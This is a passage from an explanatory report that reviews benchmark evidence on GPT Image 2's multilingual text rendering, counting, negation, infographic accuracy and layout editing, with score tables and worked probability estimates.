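| Devanagari | 94 | 90 | 66 |
| Chinese | 86 | 82 | 55 |
| Odia | 82 | 0 | 4 |
| Thai | 68 | 81 | 51 |
| Bengali | 63 | 73 | 27 |
| Hebrew | 61 | 55 | 42 |
| Arabic | 59 | 63 | 40 |
| Burmese | 32 | 13 | 0 |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may read text better. But the sentences were short and the backgrounds plain, so a crowded poster would be harder to read.

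A benchmark that used GPT-4.1 to read text in images would pass only about 27% of Bengali sentences, even if the image model had drawn them all perfectly. In rarer scripts, the models used to read the text often answered in a different script, for example transcribing Gujarati in Devanagari, and seldom left the answer blank.

Errors can also go uncounted when the model reading the text silently corrects them. To measure this in Chinese, Chen and colleagues collected 7,358 characters from 308 generated images, and human annotators found 642 of the characters malformed. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught only 54% of these. If an image model malformed one character in 100, a benchmark using a checker with that detection rate and no false alarms would report about one in 185.

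The undercount could be larger in rarer scripts. A judge that receives the requested text along with the picture, as in *UltraText Bench*, has to rely more on that text when it can read less of the script, so it could more easily accept convincing nonsense. This is an inference, since the direct measurements are for Chinese. But Kargaran and colleagues saw a related tendency in GPT-4.1. Its success on Chinese rose by more than 20 percentage points when they gave it a list of the characters in each picture, because without the list it had replaced rare characters with common ones.

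Software trained to find malformed characters has the opposite problem of flagging correct ones. TextPecker, which supplied glyph scores in TextCanvasBench, caught 76.5% of the 642 malformed characters in the test by Chen and colleagues, but only 48% of the characters it flagged were malformed. Some of the faults it found in GPT Image 2's lettering may therefore be false alarms. Chen and colleagues' verifier does much better by comparing each character with correct examples of it, but it works only for Chinese.

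Scoring rules can hide errors too. Kargaran and colleagues accept the best match among several versions of a transcript, including one with the order reversed and one with the combining marks removed. That is reasonable for comparing text-recognition software, but in a test of generated images the same rule would not penalize backwards Hebrew or missing vowel signs in Hindi, which such a test should catch.

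### Which languages have evidence behind them

OpenAI named five languages, but the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Language | Named by OpenAI | Evidence about GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Yes | Several benchmarks, plus two failures in Alibaba's report |
| Japanese | Yes | OpenAI's bakery poster and manga |
| Korean | Yes | OpenAI's hanok advertisement and water-cycle diagram |
| Hindi | Yes | OpenAI's recipe and one book title |
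| Bengali | Yes | One book title |
| Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Urdu, Gujarati, Kannada, Odia | No | One book title each |
| Arabic, Hebrew, Thai, Vietnamese, Yoruba, Burmese | No | None found |

Bengali has the weakest evidence of the five, only a few words on a book cover. Some progress probably carries over between languages that share a script. Hindi and Marathi both use Devanagari, so better Hindi lettering should help with Marathi's letters, though not with its vocabulary. Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, so its single title is the only identified sample of joined, right-to-left writing.

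A native reader could easily test the model in any of these languages. If 29 posters in a row had no mistakes, a failure rate above 10% would be unlikely, because a model that failed that often would pass all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The posters would cost about $6 at the API price for high-quality square images. The reader would need the requested text beside each poster, and the prompts would have to include small print, numbers and long paragraphs.

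## Following instructions about objects, numbers and positions

A poster can have flawless lettering and still show four cups when the user asked for three. Tests of instruction following check separately whether a picture contains the right objects, whether their number, appearance, position and size match the prompt, and whether the picture leaves out what the prompt excludes.

### One prompt, six requirements

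Suppose a user writes, "Three red cups to the left of a blue teapot. The teapot is taller than the cups. No spoons." A checklist for this prompt could have six items. The last column shows the scores for a picture that is correct except that the cups are blue and the teapot is red.

| Requirement | Question about the picture | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Does it show cups and a teapot? | Pass |
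| Number | Are there exactly three cups? | Pass |
| Attributes | Are the cups red and the teapot blue? | Fail |
| Position | Are the cups to the left of the teapot? | Pass |
| Size | Is the teapot taller than every cup? | Pass |
| Exclusion | Is it free of spoons? | Pass |

The faulty picture contains every object and colour in the prompt, so a test that only checked for red, blue, cups and a teapot would pass it. The checklist detects the swap. With partial credit, the picture scores 5 out of 6, or 83%. Under a strict rule that requires every item to be right, it scores 0. If the checklist had separate items for the two colours, the picture would score 5 out of 7, or 71%, so partial scores from different tests aren't comparable.

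Each requirement added to a prompt is another chance for an error, as is each added character in a long text. If the model met each requirement independently 95% of the time, about 74% of pictures would meet every requirement in a prompt with six, and about 36% would in a prompt with 20.

One mistake can also make a picture fail several items. If the teapot is missing, the picture fails on objects, attributes, position and size. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) uses scoring designed to avoid such repeated penalties.

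### A competitor's benchmark puts GPT Image 2 first

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test, with 18 models run on 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, in both Chinese and English. It comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops image models that compete with OpenAI's.

Their judge is called Q-Judger, like the one in *UltraText Bench*. The team trained it on more than 130,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, which 80 art-academy graduates had rated without knowing which model made each picture. It checks up to 56 details per picture and marks each relevant one as a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or excellent (100). These scores are averaged into five dimensions. Alignment, the dimension closest to instruction following, includes quantities, positions, materials and actions.

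| Dimension, Chinese prompts | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | Human rating of GPT Image 2, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58.65 | 54.77 | 54.39 | 9.48 |
| Aesthetics | 67.53 | 61.08 | 58.67 | 9.19 |
| Alignment | 65.85 | 62.40 | 59.28 | 8.96 |
| Real-world fidelity | 57.38 | 54.28 | 51.83 | 8.80 |
| Creative generation | 75.23 | 67.05 | 64.94 | 8.78 |
| Overall | 64.69 | 59.82 | 57.84 | 9.10 |

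GPT Image 2 also came first in English, with an overall score of 65.2. Alibaba's best model was fifth in both languages. A company has little reason to bias a test towards a rival, which makes GPT Image 2's first place more credible.

Each item scores 0 for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excelling, so an alignment score of 66 doesn't mean that the model followed 66% of the instructions. A model that passed every item without excelling would score 60, while one that excelled on two thirds and failed the rest would score 67. A low score does limit how many pictures could have passed. No model scored above 31.9 for physical logic, so at most 53% of the relevant pictures passed (31.9 ÷ 60). If the judge is right, GPT Image 2 therefore broke physical logic in at least 47% of the pictures where it mattered. The same calculation gives a pass rate of at most 35% for anatomy, where the best score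 was 20.9, and at most 72% for contact between people or objects, where it was 43.3.

Q-Judger's scores may be too low, though. Senior human reviewers rated GPT Image 2's quality, the dimension that includes physical logic, at 9.48 out of 10. Q-Judger's ranking of the models correlated with theirs at 0.92 for Chinese prompts, but as with TextCanvasBench, that supports only the order of the models, not the scores themselves.

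### Prompts chosen to be hard

GPT Image 2 looks much weaker on the 801 prompts in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which were selected for difficulty. The prompts average 199 words, and each has at least one requirement that current models tend to miss. For example, one prompt requires 23 dice whose faces add up to 131.

A vision model first answers easy questions about the picture, such as whether it shows dice, and the picture scores 0 if it fails any of them. To count objects, the model draws a box around each one and checks the boxes, and an ordinary program then counts the boxes. On 117 questions that needed such marks, this method raised agreement with human answers from 68.4% to 91.5%. The strict score is the percentage of tasks where the picture meets every hard requirement.

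| Strict score | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 10.1 | 20.8 | 30.4 | 41.5 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 6.2 | 17.5 | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Quantity and precision | 5.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Space and 3D | 10.7 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 11.2 |
| Physical consistency | 3.2 | 6.1 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| Requests that defy common sense | 10.1 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 27.8 |
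| Overall, including three other categories | 6.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 | 23.9 |

GPT Image 2 scored about twice as high as GPT Image 1.5 on text and nearly three times as high on symbols, but no higher on quantity or space. With partial credit, the quantity score rose from 15.0 to 17.3 and the space score from 19.3 to 24.9. The model's handling of exact numbers and positions therefore doesn't seem to have improved as much as its lettering. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT Image 2.5 twice, scores in single categories differed by up to 7 points, so small gaps in the table mean little.

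The way they selected prompts also lowers GPT Image 2's scores. They wrote their first examples to expose typical failures of GPT Image 2, and they discarded prompts that were too easy based on results from five models, including GPT Image 2 and GPT Image 1.5. They did not use GPT Image 2.5 or Nano Banana Pro in this selection, so comparing GPT Image 2 with those two models is somewhat unfair. On GenExam, a test of exam-style drawing tasks in subjects such as history, music and biology, they report a strict score of 74.6% for GPT Image 2, but neither this score nor the 10% figure is a general success rate.

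In trials that each appear to rest on a single attempt, GPT Image 2 correctly drew a still life of exactly eight objects in eight specified relations, including a green ball above a yellow box and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. It also solved a problem about three meshing gears with 10, 20 and 40 teeth, each starting with one red tooth pointing up. When the smallest gear turns once, the second makes half a turn and the third a quarter turn, and the model placed all three red teeth correctly.

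GPT Image 2 failed to draw exactly 37 red candies scattered on a table. It also failed to draw an earphone cable passing over a pen on one side and under it on the other, or a bathroom scene with keys visible only in the mirror.

Another prompt on Hu and colleagues' list of hard examples closely resembles a demonstration from OpenAI's livestream, which showed tiny writing on one grain in a heap of rice. OpenAI's picture shows that the model can do this. The prompt's inclusion on the list suggests that the model can't do it reliably, but they recorded no result for that prompt.

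### Why 37 candies are harder than eight objects

Counting gets harder faster than the numbers rise. Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026), in *NumBench*, explain part of this with a simple model. Suppose a picture has M places that can each hold one distinct object, and the generator puts n objects into places at random. Two objects that land in the same place merge and look like one. When n is small compared with M, the expected number of lost objects is approximately:

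n(n − 1) ÷ 2M

Doubling the number of objects roughly quadruples the number that disappear. With 200 places, eight objects would all stay separate about 87% of the time. With 37 objects, about three would disappear on average, and all 37 would stay separate only 3% of the time.

Arranging objects in a grid keeps them from overlapping. In NumBench, prompts that asked for a grid scored an average of 0.45 out of 1, compared with 0.32 for random arrangements. This may be why OpenAI could show a correct grid of 36 items for GPT Image 1.5, while GPT Image 2 failed with 37 scattered candies. Hu and colleagues told the software that drafted their prompts to avoid exact counts in regular layouts because models never fail them.

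The collision model can't explain pictures with too many objects. NumBench's OpenAI pictures came from DALL·E 3 in early 2025, not GPT Image 2. But accuracy fell in all nine systems as the requested number rose towards 100, so the problem isn't specific to one design. Scores above 50 objects are rough because the human counters often disagreed at those numbers.

Automatic counting scores need caution at lower numbers too. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several judges on the same pictures, with tasks such as counting chairs, drawers and clover leaflets. When two people both considered a picture countable, their counts matched 98.4% of the time. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model, matched the human count for only about 60% of the countable clover pictures. Every judge understated the gap between two image models by 7.5 to 25 percentage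 points compared with the human count. When the researchers added a third model, all four judging set-ups they tried reversed the human ranking of that model and one of the others. The study didn't include GPT Image 2, but a small lead in any automatic counting test could be an effect of the judge.

Code may work better than an image model for a picture that must contain an exact number of things. Hu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, write web pages that drew what their prompts described. It scored 40.8 on quantity, about three times GPT Image 2.5's score. The results were less attractive, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for aesthetics against 5.51.

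### What the picture should leave out

A good test of exclusion also checks that the wanted objects are there, because a blank picture would pass the "no spoons" item. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompts such as "a non-wooden bench", counting a park without a bench as a failure. It tested 11 set-ups of openly available models. Accuracy on colour was 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" but 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". In 41.5% of all failed statements, the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

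The forbidden word may cause trouble, because training pictures with "red" in their captions usually show something red. OpenAI's models seem to handle negation better than open ones. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares the pictures for each negated prompt with those for a matching positive prompt. GPT Image 1.5 and an older Google model scored more than three times as high as the open models.

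The evidence on GPT Image 2 consists of a few trials by Hu and colleagues. One prompt described a bright pink note stuck to the back of a microwave oven and asked for a picture from the front. GPT Image 2 correctly drew a plain microwave, while ByteDance's Seedream failed. GPT Image 2 also hid large red text on the underside of a book, as it should have. The researchers considered these prompts too easy, since a language model could solve them by deleting the hidden item from the prompt before drawing starts.

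GPT Image 2 tends to add things when the prompt doesn't exclude them. Willison's example was a road sign he hadn't asked for, and WeGenBench found a lot of extra text. None of these tests shows whether adding "no other text" to the prompt would prevent this.

### Long prompts and deliberate typos

Long prompts often contain more requirements, so failures caused by the requirements can look like effects of length. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque separated the effects of length and number of requirements using 1,140 prompts that combine up to seven skills, including counting, colour, size and position. They tested DALL·E 3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and four open models, but not GPT Image 2.

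The number of requirements and objects mattered far more than prompt length. An increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a drop of 0.36 standard deviations in counting accuracy, while length had no measurable effect. The pattern was similar for position, size and colour. Length mattered more in two cases, as longer prompts were associated with less accurate emotions on people's faces but slightly fewer incomplete or deformed people and objects.

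They also re-examined an older benchmark, TIIF-Bench, which had reported that longer prompts affect accuracy. One of its short prompts places a cup to the left of a pig. The long version adds that the cup is ceramic or porcelain and the scene is quiet, so the model has more details to get right. In more than 90% of the pairs they analysed, the long prompt added content of this kind. This suggests that each object or condition added to a poster prompt increases the risk of error, while a long explanation does little harm.

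As the prompts got harder, counting accuracy fell by 71% and colour accuracy by 19%. In the most demanding combination, Gemini 3.1 Flash still got 96% of colours right, but only 70% of counts.

The same study found that models have difficulty rendering deliberate typos, which pose the same problem as rare surnames and invented brands. In about 30% of the failures, the models produced a different misspelling from the one requested.

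### Two maps and 13 minutes of thinking

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how GPT Image 2 handles precise positions in two diagrams, each a single case.

The first is a board-game map of 8 × 8 tiles, with objects at given coordinates. GPT Image 2 drew a clean grid and a correct legend in a convincing game-map style, and placed the river, bridge, hill and one house roughly where the prompt specified. But two houses meant for F5 and G6 ended up at about F6 and G7, and the market meant for D7 was close to D8. A player would not notice these errors without the list of coordinates. The three objects all moved one row in the same direction, so a single error in counting rows could explain all three.

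The second is a metro map for an invented city. The picture looks professional, and half of the main rules hold.

| Rule in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| 18 stations | Correct |
| Three stations shared by exactly two lines | Correct |
| The Green line forms a loop | Correct |
| One central station shared by all four lines | Only three lines meet there |
| Red and Blue cross twice but share one station | They cross once |
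| Yellow branches after its third station | The branch is in the wrong place |

The model spent 13 minutes and 15 seconds thinking before it drew this map. Wu and colleagues then gave the picture and the prompt to GPT-5.5 and asked what didn't match. GPT-5.5 found all the major errors in nine seconds. OpenAI says thinking mode can check its own work, but in this case it either ran no check or the check didn't lead to a correction. Users can run the same comparison by uploading the picture and its prompt to a language model, as long as they also check the answer.

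None of these tests compares instant mode with thinking mode on the same prompts. The Decoder did compare them on its horse-and-astronaut picture, which both modes got right, but that was only one prompt.

An experiment with GPT Image 2.5 gives indirect evidence of where thinking mode might help. Hu and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the GenOlympiad prompts before they went to the image model, which resembles the planning stage of thinking mode. The overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. On tasks with a hidden calculation, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, because the language model could work out the answer and put it in the prompt. On space and 3D, it fell from 18.4 to 12.5, and the score with partial credit barely changed. If thinking mode works in a similar way, it should help most when the answer can be put into words, and much less when the difficulty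 is drawing each object in exactly the right place.

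## Infographics, posters and interfaces: correct facts and controlled edits

An infographic can be clear and correctly spelled but still get facts wrong. Suppose GPT Image 2 makes a poster about Mount Everest that gives the height as 8,489 metres instead of 8,849. The model miscopied the number if the prompt contained the right height, but supplied it itself if the prompt only said "include the height".

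The two mistakes look identical. A reader can find a copying error by comparing the poster with the prompt, but has to consult another source to find a wrong fact that the model supplied.

### Copied text and supplied facts

*BizGenEval* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately, using 400 prompts for slides, charts, web pages, posters and scientific figures. The text prompts include the exact wording to draw, while the knowledge prompts leave out key facts. One knowledge prompt asks for a slide on "elephant toothpaste", a school experiment in which hydrogen peroxide foams up, with a balanced equation and a table of catalysts. The prompt doesn't mention that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast, so the model has to supply that fact. Other prompts test layout and attributes such as colours, icons and quantities.

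A model judge answers 20 yes-or-no questions about each picture, ten easy and ten hard. Each wrong answer takes 20 points off the score for its set, so five wrong answers in one set reduce that score to zero.

The original test covered GPT Image 1.5. The scores for GPT Image 2 come from *SenseNova-U1* (2026), a report on a competing model. The report does not list a quality setting with these scores.

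| Hard questions | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 51.6 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| Attributes | 25.8 | 81.9 | 65.6 |
| Text | 40.4 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| Knowledge | 26.0 | 74.2 | 82.6 |
| Average | 35.9 | 82.1 | 76.7 |

GPT Image 2 is much better than its predecessor and leads Google's model in layout and attributes. Its weakest area is knowledge, where its score of 74.2 means it got at least 1.3 of the ten hard questions wrong on average, compared with at least 0.8 for text. *UltraText Bench*, where it scored 99 for long texts, couldn't measure this weakness because its prompts supplied every word.

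Small differences in these scores are unreliable. The average of 82.1 corresponds to about 9% wrong answers, and the judge disagreed with human reviewers on about 9% of the questions they checked. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, a report on an Nvidia system, gives GPT Image 2 a slightly higher average of 83.2.

Neither report gives separate GPT Image 2 results for posters, web pages and charts. GPT Image 1.5 scored 41 or 42 on posters, web pages and slides but 28 on charts and scientific figures. On one chart, it labelled all five data points 12 instead of 14, 13, 12, 11 and 12.

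*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of science illustrations, also suggests that GPT Image 2 is better at following a prompt than at getting added content right. The model scored highest of the nine tested for faithfulness to instructions (0.664) and for "reasoning enrichment" (0.334), which apparently rewards relevant content that the prompt didn't spell out. It came fourth for semantic precision, with 0.703 against 0.747 for the leader, Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro.

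### What web search can repair

Thinking mode's web search should help most when the model's knowledge is missing or outdated, as with this year's ticket prices. Even then, the search may fail to provide current information, as Axios's front page of old articles suggests.

Search can't correct mistakes the model makes later, when it draws the picture. The model can find the right height of Everest and still swap two digits, put the number beside another mountain, or draw Everest's bar too short. The search may also return a page with wrong information. Unless the picture cites its sources, a reader can't tell which numbers came from a search and which from the model's training.

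No published test compares GPT Image 2's factual accuracy with and without search, but experiments on other models give some idea of the effect. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reports that Nvidia raised an image generator's score on WISE, a test of world knowledge, from 46.3 to 88.6 by adding planning, optional search and a choice among several candidate pictures. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from search.

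In *InfoAgent*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain for complete infographics. They gave 200 requests to Alibaba's Qwen-Image, first without and then with relevant evidence in the prompt. With the evidence, the share of factual claims that were unsupported or contradicted fell from 1.63% to 1.18%, but the share of infographics that met every requirement rose only from 17.5% to 19.5%. Each request had about eight requirements, including exact text and links between labels and pictures, and evidence alone does little for those. GPT Image 2 draws text far better than Qwen-Image, so it might benefit more from the same evidence.

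### Correct labels on the wrong bars

A chart can also be wrong when every number printed on it is right, for example if the bar labelled 60 is no taller than the bar labelled 40. Designers use the term "encoding" for the translation of values into heights, angles or areas.

*IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks encoding and nine other aspects of an infographic, including its title, axes and legend. It uses 600 prompts for 30 types of infographic, and a model judge answers yes-or-no questions about each result. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), a later report from the developers of SenseNova-U1, includes scores for GPT Image 2.

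| Share correct | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | 60% | 99% | 98% |
| Axes | 54% | 98% | 93% |
| Data complete | 38% | 89% | 84% |
| Encoding | 48% | 61% | 86% |
| All questions | 55% | 88% | 90% |
| Infographics with no errors | 12% | 38% | 49% |

The last two rows differ so much because each infographic has about nine questions. If errors were independent, about 32% of infographics would have none. The actual figure is 38%, which suggests that the errors cluster somewhat.

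GPT Image 2 seems to trail Nano Banana Pro because of encoding. In the other nine categories, GPT Image 2 was ahead or within one percentage point. The bars or slices in its charts are therefore worth checking against the data, even if all the labels are correct.

### Why a sixth panel moves the other five

Once users find a mistake, they need to correct it without damaging the rest of the image. A small addition to an infographic can force changes everywhere, unlike removing a tree from a photograph, which affects only the area around it.

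Suppose an infographic titled "Five steps to a home composter" is 1,500 pixels wide, with five equal panels in a row and an arrow between neighbouring panels. The user wants a new step between the third and fourth. Each panel has to shrink from 300 pixels to 250 to fit six in the same width.

| Panel | Left edge before | Left edge after | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 300 | 250 | 2 |
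| Third | 600 | 500 | 3 |
| New | – | 750 | 4 |
| Old fourth | 900 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Old fifth | 1,200 | 1,250 | 6 |

The first panel stays in place but gets narrower, and every other old panel moves. With margins of 30 pixels on each side and letters 10 pixels wide, a line of text now holds 19 characters instead of 24. A 96-character caption grows from four lines to at least six, so the panels have to become taller or the type smaller. The infographic also needs five arrows instead of four and new numbers on two panels, and the title should read "Six steps".

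An image model therefore has to redraw nearly all the text to add one panel, so even a small error rate adds up over repeated edits. At 99.99% accuracy per character, 600 characters of existing text would have only about a 55% chance of remaining free of errors after ten such edits.

### Four kinds of edit

*InfoEdit* tests this kind of rearrangement, which its authors call reflow. They built 1,000 infographics, 800 as web pages in HTML and 200 as PowerPoint slides, and wrote four instructions for each:

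- Expand the text of one element by 5 to 30 words.
- Insert one to five new elements, such as steps in a process.
- Swap one to three pairs of whole blocks.
- Reshape the canvas, for example from portrait to landscape.

The image models received only the instruction and a picture of the infographic. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, then judged whether each result contained the requested change and whether the content of all other elements stayed intact, though those elements could move or shrink. An edit counted as a success only if it passed both checks.

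| Edit | GPT Image 2: change made | GPT Image 2: rest preserved | GPT Image 2: success | Nano Banana Pro: success | Nano Banana 2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand text | 99.0% | 86.7% | 85.9% | 57.8% | 52.6% |
| Insert element | 85.4% | 80.7% | 72.0% | 40.2% | 39.0% |
| Swap blocks | 29.0% | 79.2% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| Reshape canvas | 96.3% | 65.1% | 64.4% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
| Average | – | – | 62.0% | 41.6% | 38.0% |

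GPT Image 2 led by about 20 points on average. The other five models, from Google, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Black Forest Labs, averaged 5% or less. Nano Banana Pro did better than GPT Image 2 on swaps.

The swaps may have failed because the model misidentified the blocks to be exchanged. To test this, the researchers drew numbered boxes around those blocks. GPT Image 2's success rate rose only from 25.5% to 32.9%, so moving the blocks must itself be difficult for the model.

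GPT Image 2 inserted elements successfully in 49% of circular diagrams, compared with 67% to 79% for the seven other structures. Adding a stage to a cycle means respacing all the stages and closing the loop. Converting portrait designs to landscape succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 59% for landscape to portrait.

GPT Image 2's average over the four edits fell from 62.0% to 57.7% on the Chinese versions, while Nano Banana 2's fell further, from 38.0% to 30.8%. The researchers used a language model to translate the infographics for this pilot, which they don't present as a complete multilingual test.

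The judge is more reliable here than in many image benchmarks. It agreed with the majority of three human experts on 92% of 800 GPT Image 2 results, close to the 94% agreement among the experts. It passed slightly too many edits, 62% compared with the roughly 59% that its error rates imply the experts would have passed.

### Where GPT Image 2's edits fail

*InfoEdit* sorts GPT Image 2's failures into nine types and reports the shares of the most important ones. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates shows how often a user would run into each problem.

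| Edit | Failed edits | Error type | Share of failures | Share of all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand text | 14.1% | One element covers another | 31% | 4% |
| Insert element | 28.0% | New element in the wrong place | 42% | 12% |
| Swap blocks | 74.5% | Blocks not exchanged correctly | 79% | 59% |
| Reshape canvas | 35.6% | Visual style changed | 47% | 17% |
| Reshape canvas | 35.6% | Structure broken, such as a redirected arrow | 38% | 14% |

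Incomplete content, where the new text or element is cut off or partly missing, causes few of the failures in text expansion. No type of error in carrying out the requested change caused more than 4% of them. Incomplete content can still occur with insertions. One instruction asked for a row of four new cards about Denver's economy, and the edited picture had only three.

The written analysis gives no separate share for rewritten text elsewhere in the image. If the shares for each edit add up to 100%, the published figures leave at most 15% of the failures in reshaping and 21% in swapping for this error. The paper illustrates it with a picture from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, not GPT Image 2.

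The remaining error types are lost elements, altered content inside swapped blocks, and infographics that the model reshaped as if they were flat pictures. Lost elements are especially easy to overlook when a user checks only the requested change. In one case, the model was asked to lengthen a card about bulk pricing. The new text was correct, but the neighbouring card, "Site delivery", had disappeared.

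### Editing pixels and editing code

Many infographics start as code. An HTML page stores each panel as a separate block of text with styling instructions, and a browser computes the layout. If the code divides a row equally among its panels, adding a sixth panel to a row of five takes one new block, and the browser recalculates the widths and line breaks. The user or model still has to correct the title and any step numbers typed by hand.

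*InfoEdit* compares the two methods by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro each infographic's source code along with its picture. Gemini edited the code, and ordinary software turned the result back into an image. Its average success rate was 61.6%, almost the same as GPT Image 2's 62.0%, but the two models' rates differ more when the results are split by file type.

| Success rate | HTML: GPT Image 2 | HTML: code editing | PowerPoint: GPT Image 2 | PowerPoint: code editing |
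|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand text | 85.5% | 77.6% | 87.5% | 32.0% |
| Insert element | 71.9% | 79.5% | 72.5% | 37.0% |
| Swap blocks | 25.9% | 68.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| Reshape canvas | 64.0% | 52.9% | 66.0% | 22.5% |
| Average | 61.8% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 30.1% |

Code editing won on HTML and lost badly on PowerPoint. The overall tie depends on the benchmark having four HTML files for every PowerPoint file. With equal numbers of each, code editing would have averaged about 50%.

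PowerPoint may be harder because a slide usually stores a fixed position for each shape, so the model has to calculate the moves that a browser would make automatically. The editing method also differed, because Gemini rewrote the HTML page directly, but for PowerPoint it received a text description of the slide and wrote a program to change it.

Code has its clearest advantage in swapping. Each block has its own section in an HTML file, so a model can exchange two blocks without redrawing any text. GPT Image 2 was better at reshaping, which requires rearranging the whole page.

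Gemini 3.1 Pro both edited the code and judged the results, so it may have been lenient towards its own edits. The researchers checked its judgments against human experts only for image models. Code editing also requires the source file, whereas GPT Image 2 can work from a screenshot.

### Tracing a claim from source to picture

InfoAgent, built by Li and colleagues, combines an image model with code so that it can trace and repair individual claims. It starts with a plan that lists each piece of information in the infographic, the passage that supports it, its place on the page and the checks it must pass. The system leaves out any factual claim that has no supporting passage.

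InfoAgent then builds the picture in three layers. An image model paints the background and illustrations. Code produces the exact text, numbers and charts, and more code draws the arrows and labels that connect them. Because the system records which item in the plan produced each part, it can trace an error to its cause.

If the label "42%" is correct but its arrow points to the wrong slice of a pie chart, InfoAgent finds the slice that the plan specifies and redraws the arrow. If the repair also moves the label, InfoAgent checks that the label doesn't cover a neighbouring number or source note. It accepts a repair only if the parts that should be unaffected still pass their checks. When a check is inconclusive, it records the result as unknown instead of passing it.

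Local repairs worked better than regenerating the whole image. On 120 infographics with errors, local repairs fixed 78% of the critical mistakes and changed 12% of the canvas on average. Regeneration fixed 68%, changed 67% of the canvas and introduced more new errors.

On IGenBench, InfoAgent got 45% of infographics entirely right before repairs and 59% after them. *SenseNova-U1.5* reports 38% for GPT Image 2, but the comparison is indirect because Li and colleagues didn't test GPT Image 2 themselves. InfoAgent used Qwen-Image for its illustrations, and Qwen-Image alone got only 2% right, so much of InfoAgent's accuracy must come from its planning and code.

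Most of InfoAgent's infographics had faults even when every claim had a source. On the 200 requests with evidence bundles, 23.5% of the infographics met every requirement before repair and 28.5% did afterward. Incomplete or contradictory sources caused some of the remaining failures. Others came from uncertainty about where objects were in the painted layer, or from layout problems too large for a local repair.

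### What a designer still lacks

GPT Image 2 returns only pixels, even when the picture looks like a finished poster or app. To change the price of a cappuccino on a menu from 4.20 to 4.50, a designer has to paint over the old price or ask the model for another edit, then check the rest of the menu. In an editable file, the designer would only have to retype one digit.

GPT Image 2 also can't guarantee exact fonts. It draws letters that may resemble a company's typeface but may not match it exactly, and two copies of the same letter may differ. A font file, by contrast, fixes the outline of every letter and the spacing between letters. Naming a font in the prompt describes the desired look but doesn't load the font file.

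Resolution limits large prints too. For an A2 poster, which is 59.4 centimetres high, the API's size limits allow about 3,424 × 2,416 pixels, or 146 pixels per inch. Printers commonly request about twice that, 300 pixels per inch. Software can enlarge the picture but can't recover detail missing from small letters, whereas text stored as outlines stays sharp at any size.

Screen readers, which read a page aloud, can't read words stored only as pixels. A short written description may be enough for a simple poster, but a dense infographic also needs its full text and data in a form screen readers can read. Text in a picture also can't rewrap when someone enlarges it on a phone. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, therefore call for real text instead of images of text in most cases.

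A picture of an app or website is only a mock-up. Its buttons don't work, and it doesn't show what happens when a name is too long for its box or a user makes an error. Developers still have to build the interface, though coding models can now do much of that work. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* reports that one of Nvidia's models scored 0.948 out of 1 for rebuilding web pages from pictures, and that all of its pages displayed successfully. The rebuilt page has editable text, but someone should check it against the original wording, since the coding model may have copied a misspelling from the picture or misread a correct word.

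When text must be exact, it is safer to have GPT Image 2 produce only the illustrations and to add the words in a design program. The InfoAgent experiments support this approach. When Li and colleagues had the image model draw the text and numbers instead of producing them with code, the score for matching the required text fell from 96.5 to 85.2. The drop would probably be smaller with GPT Image 2, but the designer would still lose editable text.

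## What use since the launch has shown

When OpenAI opened the API, it told developers that gpt-image-2 was for production work, with images "usable without heavy cleanup". Its developer guide is more cautious, and the limits it describes matter most to people who make many pictures.

### Making 100 posters

Besides trouble with text placement and layout, OpenAI's guide lists two limits that affect a series of images. The models may not keep recurring characters or brand elements consistent from one image to the next, and a complex prompt can take up to two minutes. Both would matter to a festival that needs 100 posters, one for each event, with the same logo and about 1,000 characters of text on each. The guide's list covers all GPT Image models, including the successors, so it doesn't show how often GPT Image 2 in particular has these problems.

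The images are cheap to generate. The last column of the table below assumes that 37% of attempts have no errors, which is the expected rate for an image containing 1,000 characters if each is rendered correctly 99.9% of the time. The real rate is unknown and probably varies with the quality setting.

| Quality and size | 100 posters, one attempt each | 100 flawless posters, 2.7 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
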